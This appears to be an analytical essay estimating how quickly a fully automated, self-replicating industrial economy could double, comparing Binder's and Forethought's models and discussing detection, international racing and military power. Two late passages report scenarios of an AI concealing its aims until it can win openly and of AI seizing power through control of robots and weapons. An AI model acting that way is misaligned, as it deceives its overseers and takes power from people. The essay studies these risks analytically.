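| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
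|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other costs of having human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, less durable equipment and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| Without those human costs, and with older methods for goods comparable in physical units | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| With older methods for all comparable goods, better management and less durable equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

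The second row is the most certain, since a factory without people doesn't need offices, canteens or a payroll department. Less durable equipment also makes sense, for the same reason that Binder's fast-growing solar power system uses panels that last only a year. But nobody has worked out part by part how much cheaper such equipment could be.

Input-output tables going back to 1947 suggest that a fully automated economy might grow faster with older production methods. Since then, American industry has replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but tied up more capital for each tonne of steel. The growth rate that the tables imply if labour is free has more than halved. If robots are cheap, a 1947 mill with fifty workers may be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

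Binder found 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare with at least some of the older tables, and used the model to choose the best method for each industry from five different years. This comparison is reasonable for goods such as electricity and aluminium. For machinery, it relies on inflation-adjusted sales, which may miss improvements in precision that a modern factory depends on. The fastest estimates also combine several uncertain gains, so they are much less reliable than the one-year figure.

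### The slower start

An economy can grow at the von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries. The American economy today has many houses, shops and hospitals but few of the machine tools that make other machines. Binder modelled the shift to that mix with a simpler set of 71 industries. The model finds the fastest path that keeps everyone's consumption at or above today's level.

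The machinery and metals industries double within months, because rapid growth needs far more of their products than the country now makes. Among the industries that matter most for growth, electricity takes longest to double. It is already large, so diverting resources from other industries can't expand it much, and power plants need a lot of capital.

| Assumptions | Years until electricity and other utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
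|---|---|---|
| Factories run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency running | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Emergency running, half-year delay, half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |

In the last case, which Binder considers among the more plausible, electricity doubles in a little over four years and again in a little over two. Investing more than about 70 per cent of output would hardly help, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Scrapping unneeded buildings and machines for their materials would save a few months at most, since most existing capital is either in use or, like housing, poorly suited to making factories.

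These times are for a planner with perfect foresight who has working robots for every job from the first day. Real companies would order the wrong equipment and wait for each other, so the startup period would probably be longer. But companies would already have built many robots and automated factories before AI could do every job, which would shorten that period.

### Two estimates from Forethought

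Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought used two simpler methods in 2025, and each gave a doubling time of about a year. They assumed present-day physical technology and plentiful AI to direct the work.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their equipment and buildings. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The page mistakenly prints billions instead of trillions.) At that rate, factories would take 2.1 years to add as much value as their capital is worth, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as a doubling time of about two years. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time would be 0.693 times the 2.1 years, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, it would be 1.8 years.

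Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their figure upward for slow construction and the cost of labour, and downward for night shifts and better management by AI, arriving at a year or less. Their method covers only manufacturing, but a self-replicating economy also needs mines and power plants, and power plants need much more capital per dollar of output. Binder's calculation is the better guide because it uses input-output tables, which include these industries.

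The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price includes only a small share of the robot factory's cost, because the maker spreads this cost over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's robots would have to cover the cost of a new factory, raising this part of the price about tenfold. Allowing for that and for the expense of building quickly, Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years. They then shorten this to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

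They are right to give the second method less weight, because a robot earns $240,000 only while people's wages set the price of its work, and billions of robots would push that price down. Payback times also vary greatly with the robot's assumed price. Binder's cheaper robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy takes about a year to double because it mostly has to build other equipment.

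Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over physical work. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run organisations and two for office workers who move into manual jobs, then round down. The factor of three looks high. In the data Binder uses, a factory that is more productive than 90 per cent of its industry makes only about 50 per cent more than average from the same inputs, and Binder attributes only a third of that gap to causes that AI could fix.

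### Later acceleration

Growth could speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Based on learning records from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. For the economy as a whole, the figure is about three.

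Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, and each later set of three takes half as long as the set before it. An unlimited number of doublings would then take six years in total. This can't happen, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. If costs halve with every three doublings, they calculate, learning during that expansion could cut the doubling time to a few hours. But counting from the small number of existing humanoids overstates the room for learning, because the factories, mines and power plants the robots need already exist on a large scale. Solar power on Earth allows only about eight to twelve doublings of present energy use. At the same learning rate, the doubling time would fall from a year to between four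 and eight weeks before energy ran short.

Cheaper robots alone wouldn't produce even that much acceleration. In the two-product economy, improving one product helps only until the other becomes the bottleneck, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that any equipment with a slower learning rate could hold back the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises a related objection, that research productivity is falling sharply. This is a serious problem for forecasts in which growth keeps accelerating, but it doesn't affect Binder's one-year doubling, which requires no new research once AI can do the work.

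### How independent are these estimates?

The agreement between Binder's figures and Forethought's is weaker evidence than it seems because the two sets of estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting their first method. *The AI Industrial Explosion* developed partly from earlier work by Arnscheidt, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on it. Forethought also produced Moorhouse's interview with Binder. Both groups took their figures for American capital from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

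Both estimates also assume that AI and robots can do every job that production needs at a modest cost. If that is wrong, neither estimate holds. Their agreement therefore shows mainly that a detailed calculation and a rough one, made by overlapping groups of people, give similar answers to the same question.

### Tasks that resist automation

Most economists who expect slow growth doubt that assumption. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the most careful case. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which every task is essential, so the weakest links limit output however well machines do the rest. If machines did some tasks perfectly and without limit, output would rise by a factor of

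(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income now spent on those tasks. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and is below 1 when every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so perfect automation of software would add less than 1 per cent to output. Cognitive work as a whole accounts for about a third, and automating all of it perfectly would add only about 19 per cent.

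Historical evidence gives this view some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their later productivity growth, even if the machines for tasks already automated had improved as fast as they did.

Their forecast assumes that automation spreads at its historical pace and speeds up research. Income per person in 2060 is then only 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. "Infinite" here means that the equations stop working, but growth would be extremely fast well before then.

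Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. This is compatible with Binder's calculation, which starts after the last necessary task has been automated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes if machines take over every task. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

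Binder replies that many of the hardest tasks don't matter for industrial growth, because machines can make more machines without doctors or babysitters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades are caring for a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring clearly resembles work a self-replicating industry would need. Care and teaching could therefore keep national income growing slowly while the output of steel and machinery doubled every year.

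Binder argues that production could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in twenty. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise in output from perfect automation of the other 95 per cent, but it assumes that displaced workers do no other work. If people had been doing all the tasks and the displaced workers moved to the remaining ones, those tasks would get 20 times as much labour and total output would rise 72-fold. Binder's figure is cautious by comparison, provided that people can learn the remaining jobs, though retraining a lawyer to repair chipmaking equipment could take years.

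The forecast depends on uncertain numbers. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and call this measurement "heroic". In a January version of the paper, they set σ at 0.5, and perfect automation of cognitive work raised output by 50 per cent. The main forecast in that version eventually led to explosive growth. In the March version, growth levels off at about 19 per cent a year in the distant future, so fairly small changes in the inputs determine whether growth explodes.

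Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. The model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies would direct research at the tasks holding them back. It also has no category for AI workers whose numbers can grow through investment, and it relies on decades of data that barely reflect recent AI progress. Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a better model.

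In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human workers, and expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour around 2030. On that basis, he forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. His evidence is mainly the rapid improvement of AI on cognitive tasks, which is weaker evidence about repairs and wiring because a robot doing that work also needs durable hands and practice with awkward cases.

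### Who would buy the output?

Most of the output in a fast-growing machine economy would go to other machines. This is a response to another objection, that production exists to satisfy people and nobody wants a new car every other day. A steelworks sells to a machine-tool factory, which sells to a robot factory, which supplies workers to the steelworks. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes much of such an economy as a closed loop, because the preference for services from other people is a human one that machines lack.

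The loop will grow only if its owners want it to, perhaps to consume more later or to keep up with competitors. According to Binder, bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so the desire to consume more could justify at least three doublings. If people consumed half the output along the way, the economy and the flow of goods to them would both double every 20 months. Growth beyond that living standard would depend on rivalry or ambition, which can't be predicted from the tables.

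### Slow adoption

New technology has often taken decades to change production. Early electric factories kept the layout of steam-powered ones, with a single shaft driving every machine. They gained most from electricity only after their owners rearranged them around separate motors. survival8 (2026) uses this example to argue that AI may also take decades to raise growth.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* replies that AI has so far spread extraordinarily fast and that many expected obstacles have not appeared. This evidence is mostly about software, which people can download more easily than a factory can install robots. Binder adds that robots would fit into existing workplaces more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars, which needed roads and fuel stations first.

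A stronger reply is that a few early adopters could be enough. Binder considers investors who build an automated sector beside the ordinary economy and reinvest everything it makes. If they start by diverting 13 per cent of national output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they start with 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Cutting the initial investment 130-fold delays the doubling by about seven years because the new sector needs about seven more doublings of its own to make up the difference. This works only if the small sector can already build everything it needs or easily buy the rest. If it relies on suppliers who are slow to automate, they will limit its growth.

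### Regulation

Governments could slow a machine economy by requiring permits, or forbid it altogether. Moorhouse's introduction to the Binder interview describes annual doubling as the result "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". But the version of the model with a separate delay for each industry includes no time for permits.

The delay equation gives a rough estimate of how permits would affect growth. If permits extended the wait for new equipment to five years, the one-product economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 8.3 months, which is still far faster than any national economy grows today. A cap on the number of power plants would have a much larger effect, because it would limit the economy's size as well as its growth rate.

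Binder doubts that bans would last. If one country banned the machines, another could build them and soon have a much larger industry, and the temptation to lift the ban would grow with every doubling. This argument is strongest where countries compete and can get the equipment freely. A country can give up a technology that its neighbours still use, as Germany did when it closed its last nuclear plants in 2023 while France kept most of its own running. But France's reactors did not double every year, so Germany's decision did not put it at a rapidly growing disadvantage.

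### Dollars instead of tonnes

Input-output tables record purchases in dollars, but a factory needs particular amounts of steel and electricity. A dollar spent on machinery might buy part of a lathe or part of a vending machine, and only the lathe helps build another factory. Prices would also change enormously if labour became almost free.

Binder replies that the tables divide the economy finely enough to follow physical quantities closely, and notes that in 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used such tables to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Price changes are less of a problem than they seem, because a dollar's worth of steel at 2017 prices is a fixed amount of steel. But Leontief was predicting an economy much like the one his tables described. Binder's fastest-growing economy makes far more machinery and metal and hardly any consumer goods,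 so an industry's average figures may not fit the products that economy would need.

Grouping different products together could bias the result either way. So far, finer detail has raised the estimate, from 0.71 with 71 industries to 0.79 with 398. But even the detailed version has capital-use figures for only about 70 groups of industries. It therefore assigns a chip plant the average capital use of all computer and electronics makers, including those that only assemble finished parts. Chip plants need much more equipment per dollar of output than that average, so the model probably understates what it would take to double them. Physical data on the few dozen industries that matter most, such as the machine-hours and kilowatt-hours needed to make each lathe, would test the estimate better than more detailed dollar accounts.

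## From a seed factory to world industry

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* that everything people have built and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. A 100-tonne seed factory would have to double about 33 times to match that. This would take 33 years at one doubling a year, or about a year and a half at 16 days per doubling, the figure for Binder's lightweight solar power system.

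The last few doublings add nearly all the mass. After 17 doublings, just over half the number needed, the system weighs 13 million tonnes, about a hundred-thousandth of its final mass.

Most of the 1.1 trillion tonnes is concrete and gravel. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that buildings make up about half of the mass, and that roads and other transport infrastructure make up a third. Movable objects weigh only about 17 billion tonnes, and the machinery for manufacturing and construction weighs about 4 billion. A seed factory could match the mass of that machinery after 25 doublings. Galbraith and colleagues warn that such estimates are often uncertain by more than a factor of three, but a threefold error would change the number of doublings by only 1.6.

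Few builders would need to start with 100 tonnes. If machinery costs $20 a kilogram, roughly the price of a new car, a million tonnes costs $20 billion and saves 13 doublings. A country that converts its existing industry saves far more:

| Starting point | Doublings to 1.1 trillion tonnes | At one a year | At one every six months | At one every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-tonne seed | 33 | 33 years | 17 years | 1.5 years |
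| 1 million tonnes of machinery | 20 | 20 years | 10 years | 11 months |
| A tenth of the world's stock | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 20 months | 2 months |
| Three-tenths of the world's stock | 1.7 | 21 months | 10 months | 4 weeks |

The last two rows are too optimistic, because an existing economy has the wrong mix of equipment. In one of Binder's more plausible cases, electricity takes 6.6 years to quadruple. If later doublings took two years each, a country with a tenth of the world's stock would need about nine years to reach today's world total. That is still much sooner than a 100-tonne seed that doubles yearly would get there.

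### When outsiders would notice

The table shows NASA's lunar factory, a disc 120 metres across, scaled up at an assumed rate of one doubling a year. It also gives a low estimate of power, which counts only the 13 megajoules needed to make each kilogram of steel.

| Doublings | Mass | Land | Power, NASA's design | Power, steel only | Soil or ore for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tonnes | 0.01 km² | 1.7 MW | 0.03 MW | 4,500 tonnes |
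| 7 | 12,800 tonnes | 1.4 km² | 220 MW | 3.7 MW | 580,000 tonnes |
| 10 | 102,000 tonnes | 12 km² | 1.7 GW | 29 MW | 4.6 million tonnes |
| 13 | 819,000 tonnes | 93 km² | 14 GW | 230 MW | 37 million tonnes |
| 17 | 13 million tonnes | 1,500 km² | 220 GW | 3.7 GW | 590 million tonnes |
| 20 | 105 million tonnes | 12,000 km² | 1.8 TW | 30 GW | 4.7 billion tonnes |

Satellites could detect such a factory from the beginning. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the world's land about every five days at 10 metres per pixel, so the original disc would fill more than 100 pixels. But it would look like a warehouse or a small quarry. After seven doublings it would be as big as a large car plant, and after 17 it would cover almost as much land as Greater London.

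It would also show up early in electricity records. In the United States, operators of grid-connected power plants of one megawatt or more must report to the government. A site using 220 megawatts would draw about as much as 180,000 American homes, so a grid operator would have to plan for it. After 17 doublings, a system with the power needs NASA estimated would use about 6 per cent of the world's electricity, though it would make up only a hundred-thousandth of human-made mass. The steel-only estimate is about a sixtieth as high, so a system that matched it would reach any given level of power use about six doublings later.

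If the power came from outside, the factory would release about 150 watts of heat per square metre, compared with average sunlight of about 200. As the factory grew, the warm patch would get larger but not hotter. A solar-powered factory would add much less heat, but at a sunny site on Earth its panels would need nearly four times as much land as the factory itself.

The system would need about 60 lorry loads of soil or ore a day after seven doublings, and about 500 after ten. With 96 per cent closure, it would also need to buy about 500 tonnes of imported parts in the year after its seventh doubling, and twice as much the following year. Suppliers would probably notice these purchases well before they showed up in national trade statistics. Purchases would reveal less as closure improved.

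Outsiders would take longer to recognise what the factory was than to see it, because many ordinary solar farms and data-centre sites also double in size within a year during construction. The factory would differ by doubling several times in a row and putting a large share of its output back into itself. If outsiders recognised these signs after ten doublings, the system would need 15 more to match the world's manufacturing and construction machinery. Those would take 15 years if it doubled yearly, or eight months if it doubled every 16 days.

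Fast growth also makes statistics go out of date quickly. A trade report that is two months old would understate the size of a system that doubles yearly by about 11 per cent. If the system doubled every 16 days, it would have grown more than 13-fold since the report.

A country that converted its existing industry would be easy to see, since its factories already appear in the statistics. It would be harder to tell whether an investment boom was turning into self-replication. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Orders for machine tools would be an earlier sign than electricity use, because the machinery industries can double within months.

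### Heat from microscopic replicators

Replicators too small to see could be harder to detect. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Freitas tested this scenario in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) by calculating how much heat the replicators would release.

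Freitas estimates that the smallest replicator able to feed on living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else limited growth, the descendants of one such machine could use up all the carbon in living things in about two hours. But wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from a single starting point.

Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building the machines releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram. He estimates that the Earth's living matter weighs about 5 trillion tonnes, so converting it all into machines would release 5 × 10²³ joules. To limit surface warming to 4°C, that heat would have to be spread over about 20 months. This rate is 19 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, about five times what a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. If the replicators were faster and the last doubling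 took only 12 days, the surface would reach the boiling point of water.

The 20-month figure is probably too long. Freitas applies the 100 megajoules to each kilogram of living matter, although he defines it as the energy released per kilogram of finished machine. Living matter is only 23 per cent carbon, so if the machines were pure carbon, they would weigh less than a quarter as much as the matter they consumed, and the process would take under five months. Replicators that released less heat could work even faster. Freitas also leaves out the heat that the oceans absorb, which would delay the rise in global temperature. But the replicators would heat the plants they were consuming before they warmed the whole planet, and infrared satellites could detect the warm patches.

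Freitas also considers replicators that feed on methane stored beneath the seabed. A change of 1°C over 100 metres of water would stand out from natural variation, and producing it across the whole seabed would take about 2 terawatts. Replicators that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds would release that much once they weighed 20,000 tonnes in total, by which point they would have used less than a billionth of the available carbon. By the same formula, replicators that took a year to copy themselves would have to weigh 630 million tonnes before their heat was detectable. Slow growth is therefore harder to detect by heat, and Freitas proposes sampling soil, air and water as well as watching the surface with infrared satellites.

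Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a scenario that is harder to monitor, in which an AI hides its aims and prepares in secret until it can win openly. In one version, tiny replicators spread around the world, then multiply at a set time to make weapons. Their heat would give little warning, because the weapons could do their harm long before the replicators had used much of the biosphere.

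But the scenario requires machines far beyond anything engineers have built. Freitas thinks replicators able to consume living matter could be developed only through a long, deliberate effort, so the earliest evidence of them would probably come from laboratories. An AI that relied on ordinary factories would need land, power and ore like any other builder.

### Racing the rest of the world

Suppose outsiders notice the growth but do nothing. A bloc has a share s of world industry and grows at a rate r₁, while everyone else grows at r₂. The bloc equals the rest of the world after a time

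t = ln((1 − s)/s)/(r₁ − r₂)

If the bloc starts with 1 per cent and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year, it catches up in 6.9 years. It reaches ten times the industry of all the others about three and a half years later. The time needed depends heavily on how fast the others grow:

| Growth of the rest of the world | Years until the bloc equals the rest | World industry by then |
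|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 6.9 | 2.4 times today's |
| Doubles every five years | 8.3 | 6 times |
| Doubles every two years | 13.3 | 196 times |
| Doubles every 18 months | 19.9 | 19,000 times |
| Doubles every year | Never | – |

The race in the fourth row would need more solar power than the Earth can supply, and the one in the third row would come close to that limit. A small bloc can therefore overtake the world only if the others respond slowly or hardly at all.

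The bloc's share depends mostly on how long the others take to copy it. If they grow by 3 per cent a year for five years and then begin to double yearly too, the bloc's share stays at 22 per cent. If they take ten years, it stays at 89 per cent. Likewise, the fourfold advantage from a two-year head start in Binder's example never widens.

Limits on size could reverse that advantage. If each country can use only its own land, the leader stops growing first and the follower reaches its limit about two years later. The final ratio then depends on their land and resources. The leader would have to use its advantage, or gain control of more resources, before the follower caught up.

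### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers how a lead could widen by itself. Davidson expects growth to speed up after AI can do all work, because output can pay for more machine workers and better technology. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, which gives

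Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one country has 60 units of output and grows by 10 per cent a year at first, while another has 40 and grows by 6.7 per cent. After nine years the first has 600 units and the second 100, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 6 to 1. The leader could achieve this without attacking anyone.

Davidson then argues that trade would weaken this result, because countries that trade grow together as one large economy. A leader with 25 per cent of world output would lose to a trading bloc with the other 75 per cent, and would need more than half to win. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the United States from about 25 per cent to 70. The arithmetic works if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The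 United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. In one of Davidson's examples, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that in 19 months, and its government might accept the loss in return for lasting dominance.

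Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers of a leading model. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany, who would then build the new robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks that a small group that had seized power, or an alliance against authoritarian states, might make the effort.

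A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to become harder once AI systems do all the sensitive research, because there would be no human employees to leak it or spy on it. The reader concludes that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start in AI and nobody attacked it or imposed a strict embargo. Avoiding both would be hard, because other governments would have strong reasons to attack or impose an embargo.

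The copying objection is strong because a lead widens in Davidson's model mainly through the leader's improvements to its methods, which rivals can copy. In Binder's model, which holds technology fixed, a lead doesn't widen. Even a leader that kept more than half of world industry would therefore need years of secrecy to go on widening its lead.

Davidson also raises the problem of precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and refuse to start. He thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

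Overtaking the rest of the world would be harder for a company than for a country. Davidson imagines a company that controls the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake it. He thinks this probably wouldn't happen because he expects capital to double in about a year, although he later said that much better AI would make it more plausible.

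A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's resources could keep growing after its rivals no longer could. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources.

### From factories to military power

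Binder argues that an automated economy could turn its industrial lead into military power, because it could make more of every weapon than any rival, from shells to drones, and would need few soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could then be stronger than a much larger one. Drexler argued similarly in *Engines of Creation* that the first state to build molecular assemblers could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed.

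History gives this some support. Small Wars Journal's *The High-Tech Arsenal of Democracy* argues that, from the later 19th century, differences in industrial strength made the results of wars more predictable, as in the American Civil War. But even in that war, industrial strength took years to have its effect. The United States also failed to win in Vietnam and Afghanistan against opponents with hardly any industry.

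New production takes time to change the military balance, because armed forces already have weapons from earlier decades. Suppose two countries each have an arsenal equal to 20 years of current production and always spend the same share of output on weapons. One begins to double its output every year, and the other follows two years later. Four years after the leader starts, it makes four times as many weapons a year as the follower, but its arsenal is only 1.6 times as large. Its arsenal is 2.5 times as large after six years and 3.8 times after ten, so the follower has most of a decade to prepare its defences.

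The quality of weapons could matter more than their quantity. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, suggests that a country with twice its rival's output could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long a national economy has recently taken to double, but those doublings came with decades of research. A country that doubled its output by copying existing factories would have twice as many of today's weapons, a much smaller advantage than having weapons from 30 years in the future. The 30-year comparison makes sense only if AI speeds up research as much as production.

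Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to gain. A country that can destroy its rival's cities doesn't need to match the rival's steel output to deter an attack. The leading country would have to find and disable nearly all of those weapons or intercept them, and even a few that got through could be catastrophic. More factories would help build interceptors and sensors, but nobody knows whether any number would be enough.

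The advantage might also go to an AI instead of its owners. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that many ways for AI to take power from people depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Robots that run factories, power plants and weapons would be such infrastructure. A lead over other governments would not protect a government from an AI that controlled its robots.

Rivals could also act before the leader became too strong, either by refusing to sell it chips and other parts or by attacking. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before the reactor had begun operating, because it feared what the reactor might later produce. A self-replicating industry could provoke the same fear, and its early factories would be easier to destroy than a fully grown system spread over a continent. An attack could start the war it was meant to prevent, and it would be far more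 dangerous if the owner had nuclear weapons.

The chance to act early depends on the doubling time. If rival governments took six months to agree on a response, a system that doubled every year would grow by 41 per cent in that time, while one that doubled every 16 days could grow about 2,700-fold, given enough room and materials.
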